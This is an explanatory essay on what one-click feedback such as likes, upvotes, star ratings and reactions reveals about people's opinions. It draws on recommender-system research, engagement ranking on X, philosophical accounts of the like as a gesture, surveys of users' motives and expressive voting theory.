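# What People Express When They Like, Upvote or Rate Content

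## One-click feedback and the inference drawn from it

One-click feedback is a reaction to content made with a single action, such as a like, an upvote or downvote, a star rating, a thumb or an emoji. Websites and apps collect these reactions in very large numbers, display them as counts, and use them to decide what to show people next. Developers of AI chatbots also train models on them. Each of these uses depends on inferring from a click what the person thinks or wants.

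When a Facebook user changes their relationship status to "single" and a friend likes the update, the friend may approve of the break-up, want to offer support, or be hinting at romantic interest. *Thumbstruck* (Faucher, 2013), an essay on the thumb icon as a sign, gives this example and a harder one, a like on a post about starving children in Sudan. Presumably the person who clicks does not approve of starvation, but they may approve of the poster for raising the matter. Some likes have little to do with the content. A user who has been out of touch may click to remind an acquaintance that they exist. Others may be repaying an earlier like or liking everything on the page. Facebook records each of these as the same event, a user liking a post.

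The main kinds of one-click feedback differ in how much a person can express with them. A person can only press a like button or not press it, so disapproval looks the same as indifference. A downvote button lets people show disapproval separately. Star ratings let them show degree, and emoji reactions let them choose among sentiments. None of these lets people give a reason.

A reaction also reaches several audiences at once. Faucher lists three for the Facebook thumb: the person who posted, who receives recognition; other users, who see the total and may take it as a measure of popularity; and Facebook's software, which uses the data to select content for other people and possibly to target advertising. Someone who likes a post to comfort a friend is probably thinking only of the friend, but the like still adds one to the public count and gives the software the same data as a like from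 someone who admired the post.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that selects items for each user, divide feedback into two types. Explicit feedback is an evaluation the user deliberately gives, such as a rating or a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which someone else infers a preference, such as watching, lingering or returning. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) distinguishes the two by purpose and awareness: people giving explicit feedback know the system will treat it as a judgement, whereas people giving implicit feedback are pursuing some task of their own and may not know anyone is using their behaviour this way.

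According to *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025), explicit feedback is the clearer signal but scarce, because most users do not consistently take the extra step of rating things. Implicit feedback is abundant but noisy, because a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a user who never interacted with an item may never have seen it.

Researchers disagree about whether a like is explicit or implicit feedback. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection* counts likes and thumbs as explicit. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, class liking as implicit, along with clicking, and reserve "explicit" for actions such as marking a post "Not interested". They interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing posts, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many of these users took supposedly implicit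 actions on purpose, for example skipping quickly past a post so that the app would show fewer like it. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback". In the example that opens their paper, a student whose feed has become repetitive skips videos that she normally enjoys, hoping for something different. Software that treated her skips as dislike would wrongly infer that she doesn't enjoy such videos.

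Papers on AI use the word "implicit" even more loosely. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emojis that users attach to its replies. It calls these hearts "implicit signals", although a user has to hold a finger on the message and then select the heart. "Implicit" here seems to mean only that the reaction came from an ordinary user in passing, and not from an expert annotator following guidelines. The heart is explicit feedback by the definition above, but that doesn't establish what the user meant by it. Han and colleagues observe that people often use the heart to close a conversation on a warm note.

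### What a choice reveals

The practice of inferring preferences from behaviour comes from economics, where preferences inferred this way are called revealed preferences. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes the standard case, in which a consumer picks one bundle of goods when they could also have afforded another, and an observer concludes that the consumer prefers the first.

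This approach is appealing because choices can be observed, unlike desires. Economists had no direct measure of utility, and psychologists in the early twentieth century were trying to replace mental concepts with behavioural criteria. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. The proposal was highly influential, but economists have largely not followed it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Choice can still be evidence of preference without defining it, but it is good evidence only under certain conditions.

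An observer can infer a preference from a choice only if the person knows what the options are. Guala, a philosopher of economics, describes preferences as "belief-dependent dispositions", and on that view nobody can infer a preference from a choice without some idea of what the chooser believed. The options must also be genuinely open, since a choice made under pressure reflects the pressure as much as the person's taste. And the person's aim has to stay the same across the choices being compared. Consistent behaviour is not sufficient, because someone who reliably picked the option they wanted less would also behave consistently, and an observer would infer the reverse of what they wanted.

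Likes meet these conditions poorly. A shopper who buys one bundle gives up the other, but a user who likes one post gives up almost nothing and can like the next one too. A user who likes post A and not post B therefore hasn't chosen A over B, and may never have seen B. Users may also feel obliged to like a friend's post, and they may like one post to praise it, another to console someone and another to return a favour. Strictly, a like shows only that the user preferred pressing the button to not pressing it. Concluding that they think the post is good takes a further inference, and concluding that they want to see more posts like it takes another.

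A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, for instance in a survey. A considered preference is what a person would favour after seeing the content properly and thinking about it. Nobody observes considered preferences directly, but a survey may come closer to them than a click does if the question makes people stop and think, though people can also answer surveys carelessly. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) relies on this contrast between automatic and more reflective responses in an audit of Twitter's ranking. The audit found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them.

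### From clicks to scores

Once a site has collected reactions, it needs a rule for turning them into an order. The simplest rule subtracts:

score = upvotes − downvotes

A post with 12 upvotes and 2 downvotes scores 10. So does a post with 510 upvotes and 500 downvotes, although it has split its readers almost evenly. Sites that use stars usually take an average:

average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

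where each r is one person's rating and n is the number of ratings. Here the number of voters disappears from the result, so a restaurant with a single five-star rating ranks above one with 400 ratings that average 4.8. The spread disappears as well: a film to which everyone gives three stars ties with a film to which half the audience gives one star and half gives five. Both rules cover only the people who voted. A reader who looked and moved on changes neither number.

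Large social media platforms mostly do something more elaborate, engagement-based ranking, which means ordering content by the predicted chance that a user will click on it, like it, reply to it or linger on it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains the reason in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A platform may want users who are happy and keep coming back, but it has no good way to measure how showing one post at one moment contributes to that. Engagement is available for every post immediately, and so it serves as a proxy. The core of the calculation is a weighted sum:

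score(viewer, post) = Σ weight(action) × P(action | viewer, post)

P is a machine-learning model's estimate of the probability that this viewer will take a given action on this post. The platform sets the weights. Facebook adopted a sum of this kind in 2018, adjusted for how close the viewer is to the person posting. Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula in March 2023, as Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. The platform, now called X, has kept the same form. X (2026) lists predictions for likes, replies, reposts, time spent on a post and about a dozen other actions, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports.

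*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights that X published in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, and 20 for copying the post's link. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, post A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.075. If the same viewer has a 2% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying, post B scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.16. Post B ranks first, although the viewer is five times as likely to like post A. The formula also does not account for whether a reply is friendly, which matters because a study of 715 X users found that people were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

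*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, explains that these weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The weight for a report is −234, but this does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as a widely repeated claim had it. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. If the viewer in the example had a 0.05% chance of reporting post B, that post's score would fall by 0.0005 × 234 = 0.117, to 0.043, and post A would overtake it. After adding up the weighted probabilities, X makes further adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

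An actual like therefore affects this system indirectly, as part of the history from which the model predicts what the same user, and users who behave similarly, will do next. Its effect also depends on weights that platforms revise often. By late 2026 the weight of a like on X had risen to 0.708, according to Mick's reading of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Chatbot developers use reactions in a comparable way to train a reward model, which predicts human approval. Its scores then guide the training of another model.

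### From exposure to click

Before any of these formulas receives a click, a person has to see an item, pay attention to it, form an opinion and have some reason to react, since most opinions about most posts go unexpressed. They often also see how others reacted, because the count tends to sit beside the button, and this may affect both their opinion and their decision to click.

Faucher gives the example of a man with 99 Facebook friends who posts a photo of his new puppy and gets 33 likes. Of the other 66 friends, some never saw the photo, some saw it and did not care for it, and some liked it but did not click. The 33 likes are hardly clearer, since each may express strong or weak approval of the puppy, or friendship with its owner. Narayanan estimates that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, yet data sets built from clicks still have to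 code the absence of a click somehow. In their training data, Han and colleagues labelled a chatbot reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, although users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. The zeros therefore include both bad replies and good ones that nobody reacted to.

The dependence on the earlier steps is easy to write down. For any item,

clicks = people shown it × share who attend to it × share of those who click

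The share of readers who like a post can depend on its quality, in the sense of what people would favour on reflection, because quality can affect the opinions they form. It can also depend on readers' motives and the votes already on display. Suppose a platform shows one post to 10,000 people, half of them read it, and 2% of those readers like it, which makes 100 likes. The platform shows a second post to 1,000 people, half of them read it, and 10% of those readers like it, which makes 50. The first post has twice as many likes, even though readers of the second were five times as likely to like it.

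A click therefore identifies quality only if the other links in the chain are the same for all the items being compared, or if someone can model how they vary. Platforms can correct for exposure because they record what they showed to whom. Attention is harder to model. If a user engages with the first, third and sixth posts in a feed of ten, this partly reflects taste and partly reflects people's tendency to look more closely at the top of the page, and the software has to separate the two. An experimenter can go further by showing everyone the same items in random order with the counts hidden.

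None of this deals with motive, which click logs don't record. People have different reasons for reacting to a bereavement, a campaign slogan and a recipe, so ignoring motive produces an error that varies with the type of content. Collecting more clicks would average out random differences in motive across posts, but it does not remove this systematic error.

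## What a like or upvote says to the person who posted

Click logs don't record why people click, so philosophers and communication researchers have studied what likes mean by analysing the act itself and by asking the people who perform it. Their accounts are of roughly four kinds. A like could be an assertion, equivalent to stating "I like this". It could be an endorsement, a declaration of approval or support. It could express a feeling without stating anything, as "Yay!" does. Or it could be a social gesture, comparable to a nod, with no fixed content.

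How to read a like count depends on which of these accounts is right. If likes are assertions or endorsements, 500 likes are 500 favourable opinions, however shallow. If they are closer to nods, 500 people have acknowledged the poster but did not necessarily think well of the post.

### McDonald's argument

In *Please Like This Paper* (2021), the philosopher Lucy McDonald argues that a like is a gesture, and defends this view by ruling out the alternatives. One alternative is that a like asserts "I like this". Facebook seems to have had assertion in mind. When the product manager Leah Pearlman introduced the button in February 2009, she told users whose friends had shared something great to "let them know you like it". The assertion account explains why people enjoy getting likes. It also fits the ambiguity of likes, since "this" can mean what a post describes or the fact that someone posted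 it.

McDonald has two objections to this account. The first is that people do not treat likes as contributions to a conversation in their own right, as they do comments and photos. The second is that people argue about whether posts are true but never about whether likes are, which would be odd if every like stated something.

The expression account avoids both objections, since nobody calls "Woo!" false. McDonald rejects it because people also like sad posts. Someone who likes a friend's post about a death in the family is not happy about the death or about the friend having to write about it, and may have no positive feeling towards any part of the post. By March 2021, an Instagram post announcing the death of the actor Chadwick Boseman had over 19 million likes. People also use likes to share a negative feeling, such as when they like an angry post about a government policy because the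 policy angers them too.

McDonald concludes that no belief or feeling is common to all likes, and that only their social function is stable. She calls this function "phatic", a term from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who in 1923 described talk that creates ties between people and hardly matters as information. For example, two neighbours may remark on the rain when both know that it is raining. McDonald puts the like in the same class as a wave or a handshake, which nobody could explain without mentioning its social function, whereas a remark about the weather can also serve other purposes.

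On this account a like does two things for the poster. It shows "uptake", meaning that someone has received and interpreted the message. In conversation, listeners show this by saying "mhmm" or meeting the speaker's eye, but someone who posts online gets no such sign until somebody reacts. A like also supports the poster's "positive face", which is the politeness theorists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's term for a person's positive self-image. McDonald describes the like as a small gift of recognition, which often raises the poster's standing with onlookers and sometimes makes the post more visible. A person can show uptake without supporting positive face, as when a listener stares intently, which shows attention but isn't polite. A nod normally does both, and people nod when someone tells them bad news, so on this account liking a bereavement post is not strange.

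To support the claim that likes signal uptake, McDonald observes that many people routinely like their friends' posts out of obligation, "without really reading" them. But uptake requires reading, so these likes signal something that hasn't happened. This doesn't necessarily refute the account, because people also nod when they aren't listening. It does mean that a like is uncertain evidence that the person even read the post.

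McDonald also moves rather quickly from the claim that likes have no content common to them all to the claim that they have no conventional meaning. A signal can have a default meaning that context overrides. Applause, for example, normally shows approval, but audiences also clap out of politeness. If likes have such a default meaning, liking a death announcement should feel slightly wrong, and there is some evidence that it does. *Designing paralinguistic digital affordances for social support* (2016) reports focus groups in which young adults discussed which one-click responses would suit a system for supporting people in difficulty. The paper starts from the premise that a like's literal meaning can make it inappropriate in some situations, and the participants thought a hug would be a good alternative.

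McDonald accepts that this awkwardness may have led Facebook to add other reactions, but says that liking a sad post there is still neither unusual nor impolite. The Boseman example is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Instagram users who wanted to acknowledge the news with one click had no other reaction to choose.

### Likes in court

Police in the UK, India and Thailand have questioned or arrested people over likes. On 29 May 2017, a Zurich court held in a defamation case that someone who likes a defamatory Facebook post both endorses and disseminates it. McDonald rejects the general rule that a like is an endorsement. She argues that if likes have no fixed meaning, a court cannot presume that a person who liked a post approved of it, just as it could not presume this from a nod. A particular like may still be an endorsement, depending on who gave it, their relationship to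 the poster, what the post said and the context.

Facebook may show a liked post to the friends of the person who liked it, so a like can spread a defamatory claim whatever that person meant by it. McDonald accepts this for anyone with at least one friend or follower on the site, but does not think it settles whether the person is liable. McDonald thinks courts should also consider who the audience was, how large it was, and whether the person clicked by accident. Someone who spreads a harmful post by accident might still be negligent.

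The judges in Zurich were onlookers, and onlookers may read more into a like than the poster does. Users of X seem to expect this. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) examined what happened when X made likes private. Participants said they were less likely to like posts on topics that could damage their reputation than posts on safer topics, and making likes private increased their stated willingness to like the risky ones. They would have little reason for such caution if everyone saw a like as simple acknowledgement. Yet actual engagement with risky content did not rise after the change. What people say about their liking is therefore an uncertain guide to what they do, which is also a problem for studies of motive, since most rely on asking people.

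### What people report about their own likes

Small qualitative studies support McDonald's claim that people use likes for many purposes. In 2013 Eranti and Lonkila, in *The social significance of the Facebook Like button*, asked 26 Finnish university students in a classroom survey how and why they used the button. The students used it to express a good opinion of a post, but also to attempt dating, regulate conversations and maintain social ties. Their use of the button also depended on who else was in the audience.

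For *One Click, Many Meanings*, Hayes, Carr and Wohn (2016) ran focus groups with 25 people and interviews with 26, asking about both giving and receiving one-click responses. They distinguish "faithful" uses, which follow the button's intended purpose, from "ironic" uses, which depart from it. They found that a click may indicate as much about the relationship between two people as about the content, which McDonald could accept, but they also concluded that clicks contribute more than phatic communication. McDonald might reply that the extra information comes from the context and not from the like, though it is not obvious how to test this.

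Samples of this size can show that a use exists but not how common it is. Larger surveys suggest that enjoyment is a prominent motive. Lee, Hansen and Lee (2016), in *What makes us click "like" on Facebook?*, surveyed 213 people online and found that enjoyment and interpersonal relationships were the most salient motives. Respondents with higher self-esteem and more emotional stability tended to click to express enjoyment, while those with less of both tended to click to please others. People clicked more if they felt that others expected them to or if they were passing the time, but less if they wanted to please others.

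This last result is surprising if likes are mainly a courtesy, but it is hard to interpret. People who liked posts to please others also tended to feel more social pressure, so a regression that includes both factors may attribute to pressure some likes that came partly from a wish to please. *Facebook users' motivation for clicking the "Like" button*, a study of 743 university students, found that pleasure, usefulness, compliance, conformity and affiliation were all associated with a more favourable attitude to liking. Neither analysis shows what share of likes each motive accounts for. A regression across people shows which attitudes go together, but a person who enjoys liking things may still give most of their likes out of habit.

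If enjoyment is the most common motive, most likes reflect a favourable reaction to the post. McDonald argues that likes do not necessarily express anything positive, but most of them still could, just as many nods come from people who agree. A court deciding one case needs to know whether a like could have meant something else, while someone interpreting a count of 10,000 likes mainly needs to know how often each meaning occurs.

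The evidence is less favourable to McDonald's claim that likes have "no recognisable, conventional 'meaning'". Sumner, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the cognitive and communicative properties of Facebook Reactions and Likes*, surveyed 255 people aged 18 to 24 about the like and Facebook's emoji reactions. The respondents regarded the like as more literal in meaning than not, and rated it and the "Love" reaction as the most faithful. They apparently recognised a conventional meaning, even if they sometimes departed from it.

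People also tend to explain the likes they receive by the quality of what they posted. *The Role of Likes* (2023) describes an experiment on a mock social network called Fakebook, where some participants received many likes and others few. When asked why, 71% of those with many likes cited the content of their posts, for example that it was interesting or creative, as did 46% of those with few. Only 5% of the first group and 2% of the second gave a reason to do with themselves as people. A mock network presumably contains few old friendships that could explain a like, so Facebook users may credit their posts less often.

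The same experiment supports the part of McDonald's account about face. Participants who received few likes reported lower self-esteem during the interaction than those who received many, although a measure of more stable self-esteem did not show the same pattern. Scissors and colleagues (2016), in *What's in a Like? Attitudes and Behaviors Around Receiving Likes on Facebook*, found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to feel bad when they did not get "enough" likes, and that people cared more about who liked a post than about how many did. This makes sense if a like is a gesture, because a gesture's value depends on who makes it. Carr, Wohn and Hayes (2016), in *As social support*, likewise found that people interpret the same one-click response differently depending on the sender and the situation.

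People like things much less often than they nod. Li and Wang, in *Cyber-Personality and Liking Expression*, surveyed users of WeChat, a Chinese social media platform, first 168 people and then another 183. On average the users had 385 WeChat friends, spent 2.2 hours a day on the app and liked 1.1 posts a day. People who acknowledged everything they saw from their friends would surely like more posts than that, so users are selecting which posts to like, whether by the quality of the post or by who posted it.

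### Asking about a particular like

The survey by Lee and colleagues and the survey of 743 students were about liking in general, as a habit or an attitude. In *What's in a Like?*, Levordashka, Utz and Ambros (2021) instead had people look at posts they had recently liked on Facebook and give their motives for each one. They wanted to find out how common the motives proposed in earlier research are, and how motives vary with the content of the post, the liker's relationship to the poster and the liker's personality. They point out that earlier studies often used small samples or procedures prone to memory bias.

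Asking people about individual likes is a better method than asking why they like posts in general. To answer the general question, a person must remember many trivial acts, and will probably recall the memorable ones or fall back on a theory about themselves. Suppose someone liked 20 posts last week, 15 out of habit because close friends had posted them and five because they were very funny. If asked why they like posts, they may well answer "because I enjoy them", and a general survey would record enjoyment as the reason. If they were shown the 20 posts one at a time and asked about each, they would have a better chance of noticing that most were from close friends.

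Asking people in general what they mean by their likes also gives each person equal weight, so someone who gives 50 likes a day counts the same as someone who gives one a week, despite having far more influence on the totals. A survey that asks about each recent like, or a random sample of them, can show what a typical like means and whether people like news articles for different reasons than holiday photos.

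Asking people about particular likes still leaves some problems. They may be reluctant to admit that they clicked to flirt or to be noticed. If they clicked automatically, they may have no reason to recall and may invent a plausible one while looking at the post. The method also covers only posts that people liked. Someone may say that they liked a friend's photo because it was beautiful, but if they scrolled past ten equally beautiful photos by people they hardly know, the friendship also explains the click. To detect this, researchers would also have to ask about the posts that people scrolled past.

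### Likes given in return

Experiments can vary the circumstances of a like, so they depend less on people's insight into their own motives. *To Like or Not to Like?* (2023) reports a randomised experiment with 201 participants on whether people return likes. Participants liked close friends' posts whether or not those friends had liked theirs before. With acquaintances, they mirrored the other person's behaviour, giving likes in return for likes. The paper describes the likes to close friends as "social grooming", meaning small attentions that maintain relationships.

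The researchers also considered whether receiving a like simply puts people in a generous mood. Excitement and similar emotions appeared to explain part of the link between receiving likes and intending to give them, but only in a model that did not account for how close the two people were, so closeness seems to matter more. The experiment measured intentions, which do not always lead to behaviour, as the study of X found.

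Liking a close friend's post or returning an acquaintance's like can be a gesture to that person, and neither requires an opinion of the post. Returned likes could have a large effect on counts. Suppose two people post equally good photos to the same 200 acquaintances. One has recently liked posts by 100 of them, and the other has liked posts by ten. If one in ten acquaintances returns the favour, the first person gets ten returned likes and the second gets one, in addition to any they get for the photos themselves. Buyers and sellers who rate each other have another reason to reciprocate, because their income may depend on the score.

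McDonald suggests that like totals are a form of what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called social capital, the resources a person has through a lasting network of acquaintance and recognition. This would explain how someone can collect many likes and still be widely disliked. She distinguishes the totals from esteem because people trade likes, whereas the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit have argued that nobody can buy or sell esteem, since paying for someone's good opinion does not produce it. Some people buy likes from "click farms", where workers like thousands of posts a day for pay, and others ask for likes as a favour or promise a public mention in exchange. McDonald also worries that visible totals encourage people to post what attracts attention at the expense of truth, though she describes this part of her argument as somewhat speculative.

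### Upvotes among strangers

McDonald developed the account for Facebook, where people mostly react to friends under their own names. On Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, most users are strangers behind pseudonyms, and a poster sees a score but not who voted. An upvote can still show an author that someone read their comment, and a high score can still flatter them. But a voter cannot use an upvote to get back in touch with someone, and the author cannot return the upvote without knowing who gave it. Upvotes therefore lack much of what makes a like personal, and might be closer to pure evaluations.

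Reddit also tells users, in its official "Reddiquette", to upvote whatever contributes to the discussion and not to downvote something merely because they dislike it. Graham and Rodriguez (2021), in *The Sociomateriality of Rating and Ranking Devices on Social Media*, analysed over half a million Reddit comments containing words such as "upvote" and "downvote" to find out how users talk about voting. They found that users rarely use or discuss votes in the way Reddit intends, and instead make and enforce their own rules.

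Graham and Rodriguez group the practices they found under four themes: platform culture, voting as a prescriptive device, voting as a way of giving value material form, and voting as tied to the self. At least the last theme suggests that voting isn't a detached assessment of quality, even when it is anonymous. But the study covers what people write about votes, which they probably do mainly when a score surprises or annoys them. The comments are therefore good evidence that users have their own norms, but weaker evidence about the ordinary upvote given without comment.

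Lu (2026), in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, showed 180 people a mock Reddit page on which a parent described a family conflict and another user replied with advice. Participants could upvote the advice, downvote it or do neither, and then gave their reason. Of the 180, 147 upvoted, 11 downvoted and 22 did not vote. Among the upvoters, 56 said they agreed with the advice, 47 said they found it valuable and 39 said they liked it. Only one wanted to make the advice more visible in the forum, and only one wanted to see more advice like it, although Reddit uses votes to decide what to display prominently.

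About a third of the upvotes were for advice the voter found valuable, which is probably the closest of these reasons to Reddit's official standard. The reasons also don't show how strongly each one applied. One upvoter found the advice "comforting but not that helpful", and another agreed with only part of it.

Some of the 22 who did not vote had no strong opinion. Others thought it harsh to rate a heartfelt reply with an icon, or felt that only the parent could judge it. Three had a clearly negative view of the advice but still did not downvote, which Lu connects with the Reddiquette guideline to think before downvoting. Politeness towards a stranger can therefore keep negative opinions out of a score. This resembles the concern for face that McDonald describes, although here people show it by withholding votes.

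The results are weak evidence that upvotes are evaluations rather than gestures. Nearly everyone chose agreement, value or liking, but the survey offered upvoters only five ready-made reasons, and none was to thank or encourage the person giving advice. Anyone with such a motive had to choose "other" and write it in, and people usually pick from the list. The study also used a single advice topic and only first-language English speakers, and it asked everyone what they would do with the advice, so the 82% who upvoted is not a reliable estimate of the share of Reddit readers who would.

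Other parts of the study suggest that warmth towards the person does matter. In an earlier analysis of 6,621 advice comments on Reddit, Lu had found that higher scores were most strongly associated with encouragement of the person asking and background information about the person answering. The 2026 experiment added these features to the same piece of advice and measured their effects on a seven-point scale. An opening line that praised the parent raised the adviser's perceived warmth from 5.28 to 5.81. It had no significant effect on ratings of whether the advice could solve the problem (5.09 with the praise, 5.00 without). If voters on Reddit respond similarly, a kind answer can outscore an equally useful one that is less kind. But kindness may be part of what makes advice good, and participants who saw both features together were more willing to follow the advice.

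Upvotes among strangers seem to be evaluations more often than likes among friends are, though no study has directly compared the two using the same questions. Voters judge by several different standards, and readers can't tell from the score which ones they applied.

### Automatic likes and deliberate reactions

Facebook introduced five more reactions in 2016, including "Love", "Sad" and "Angry", which let users be more specific. McDonald sets them aside because their meaning seems more straightforward. She cites the philosopher Neri Marsili, who suggests that a person who reacts with "Haha" expresses amusement, while a like is vaguer. The like is also the only one of these symbols that shows a hand, which may suggest a gesture more than an emotion.

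The young adults whom Sumner and colleagues surveyed saw reactions as more deliberate than likes. The interface is one likely reason. *Measuring the Diversity of Facebook Reactions to Research* (2020) explains that a like takes one click, whereas users reach the other reactions by hovering over the like button until a menu opens. Users had also spent years responding to both good and bad news with the only button they had, and may have kept using it out of habit. In the paper's data on Facebook responses to research articles, likes outnumbered every other reaction by an order of magnitude.

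A reaction that takes an extra step is better evidence that the person meant something in particular, but it is not necessarily more literal. Respondents in the survey by Sumner and colleagues thought that people used the like more faithfully than the reactions, and "Angry" was the only option they did not consider more literal than not. An angry face under a news story could be aimed at the event, the article or the person who shared it. A deliberate reaction is also not necessarily a judgement of quality, since someone who chooses "Sad" expresses a feeling without saying whether the post was good.

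The additional reactions may also change what a like means. On Facebook, a person who likes a death announcement could have chosen "Sad" instead, while on a platform with a single button, the same click may be the only quick way to offer sympathy. Sumner and colleagues warn that such differences make it hard to compare one-click responses across platforms.

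## Votes that express identity and group loyalty

Someone who upvotes a comment about gun control after 5,000 strangers have voted on it has almost no influence over how the comment fares and, unlike someone who likes a friend's photo, has no relationship to maintain. Economists have long discussed the same puzzle about elections, in which millions of people vote even though a single ballot hardly ever decides the result. One answer is that many people vote expressively, to show where they stand or which side they belong to, whatever the effect on the result.

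### The theory of expressive voting

Geoffrey Brennan, mentioned earlier for his work on esteem, developed this answer with Loren Lomasky in their 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*. The theory compares two kinds of value that a vote can have for the person casting it:

value of affecting the result = p × B

value of expressing a view = E

Here p is the chance that the vote changes the result, B is the benefit to the voter if it does, and E is the satisfaction of expressing a view. B and E often favour the same vote, but they can conflict. Suppose a reader thinks a comment from their own political side is badly argued. They would pay $2 for it to end up with more downvotes than upvotes, but they would get one cent's worth of satisfaction from backing their side with an upvote.

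The reader's vote decides the outcome only if the other votes split evenly. If there are 5,000 other votes, and the reader thinks every number of upvotes from 0 to 5,000 is equally likely, the chance of an even split, p, is 1 in 5,001 and p × B is about 0.04 cents. The satisfaction of upvoting is worth about 1 cent, so the reader upvotes a comment they think is bad. With only 20 other votes, p is 1 in 21 and p × B is about 9.5 cents, so the reader downvotes it.

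These amounts are invented, and p also depends on how divided the other voters are. If each of the 5,000 had a 50% chance of upvoting, independently of the rest, the probability of an exact tie would be about 1.1%, and p × B would be about 2.3 cents, which is more than the satisfaction of upvoting. With a 55% chance each, the probability of a tie would be about 1 in 7 trillion. Expressive motives should therefore matter more on crowded posts where opinion is lopsided than in small or closely divided threads.

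In *Expressive Political Behaviour*, a survey of this literature, Hamlin and Jennings (2009) reason that people should express themselves more when an action has few consequences, because they give up little by doing so. A large electorate is only one reason an action might have no consequences. Someone may write to a local newspaper to complain about a problem and propose a remedy, just to vent, knowing that nothing will come of it. Liking a celebrity's post is similar, since there is usually no outcome to decide.

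Brennan and Hamlin (1998), in *Expressive voting and electoral equilibrium*, compare an expressive vote to cheering at a football match and contrast it with a choice in a market. Hamlin and Jennings object that cheering illustrates why people vote, but not why they might vote differently than they would if they alone decided the outcome. Manchester United fans don't cheer for the other team because cheering makes no difference to the result. Dinner-party conversation is a better illustration, because a guest may defend a policy to impress friends or enliven the debate without being willing to enact it.

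A comment's score is still evidence of quality if people only cheer for comments they think are good, but it is evidence of something else if they upvote comments they would like to see fail, as the reader in the example did.

Theorists also disagree about what voters express. In Schuessler's account, which Hamlin and Jennings summarise, people vote for an option to associate themselves with its other supporters. They may not want to join a very small group, but belonging to a very large one is less distinctive. Brennan and Hamlin instead suggest that people identify with the candidate or position itself, and abstain if none is close enough to their own views. Rotemberg's model assumes that people feel more generous towards those who agree with them, and that their self-esteem rises when they learn that others agree with them.

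Any of these motives could lead a user to like a post, whether to join the crowd that has already liked it, to back the politician who wrote it, or because it is pleasant to find someone who agrees. But the motives would produce different patterns. For example, a user needs to know who is in a crowd, or at least how large it is, to want to join it, but doesn't need to know this to back a politician.

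In a passage reproduced in DBx's *Quotation of the Day* (2019), Brennan and Lomasky also argue that when people give up almost nothing by voting, they are encouraged to express both extremes, altruism and malice, and that secrecy may favour malice. Brennan later pointed out that voters can boo as well as cheer. Anonymous downvotes let people boo the other side without risking their reputation.

Expressive votes can still be sincere. Hamlin and Jennings decline to call either expressive or outcome-oriented preferences the "true" ones. They suggest that people may come closest to a fully considered preference when they consider both the consequences and their wish to express themselves. On this account, an upvote on a post with many votes reflects something the voter cares about, but leaves out other things they would weigh if the decision were up to them.

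### Where a like differs from a ballot

The analogy with elections is imperfect because a candidate's margin of victory doesn't change the office they win, whereas every upvote changes a score. A reader who just wants the author to see a higher number is certain to succeed, so p is 1. One more upvote is presumably worth very little on a comment that has 5,000, but it may mean a lot to the author of a comment that has three. Much online voting takes place in small threads, where the argument that a single vote makes no difference is weak.

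Likes can also bring a private benefit that ballots do not. Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024) quotes X telling its users, "Liking more posts will make your For you timeline better." This benefit does not depend on how anyone else votes, but it isn't expressive either. Hamlin and Jennings make a similar point about trade unions, whose members may join for insurance discounts rather than to express solidarity. Users who want to improve their feed have a reason to like what they want to see more of. This may restrain group loyalty, since users who like dull posts from their own party can expect to see more of them.

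Ballots are normally secret, while the audience for a like varies from site to site. Hamlin and Jennings argue that expression requires at least a possible audience, but that people can be their own audience. They compare this to the "warm glow" of giving to charity. They also suggest that someone may vote in private for the views they defend in public, to avoid feeling inconsistent. So the theory does not predict that expressive voting stops when nobody else is watching, which makes the theory harder to test.

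### Agreement and upvotes on Reddit

If people vote to express their views, they should upvote what they agree with. In Lu's survey about family advice, agreement was the most common reason for upvoting. Political topics are a more obvious place to look for group loyalty. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) surveyed 58 active members of 12 political subreddits (Reddit's individual forums) on topics including abortion, affirmative action and military spending. For each topic, participants chose which of two opposing statements they agreed with and estimated whether most members of the subreddit would agree too. They then rated how likely they would be to post the view themselves, and to upvote it if someone else posted it.

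Participants said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of their own views that they thought most group members shared, and 65.4% of those that they thought most members did not share. The lower figure shows reluctance to support a view that seems unpopular in the group. The researchers did not ask whether participants would upvote statements opposing their own views.

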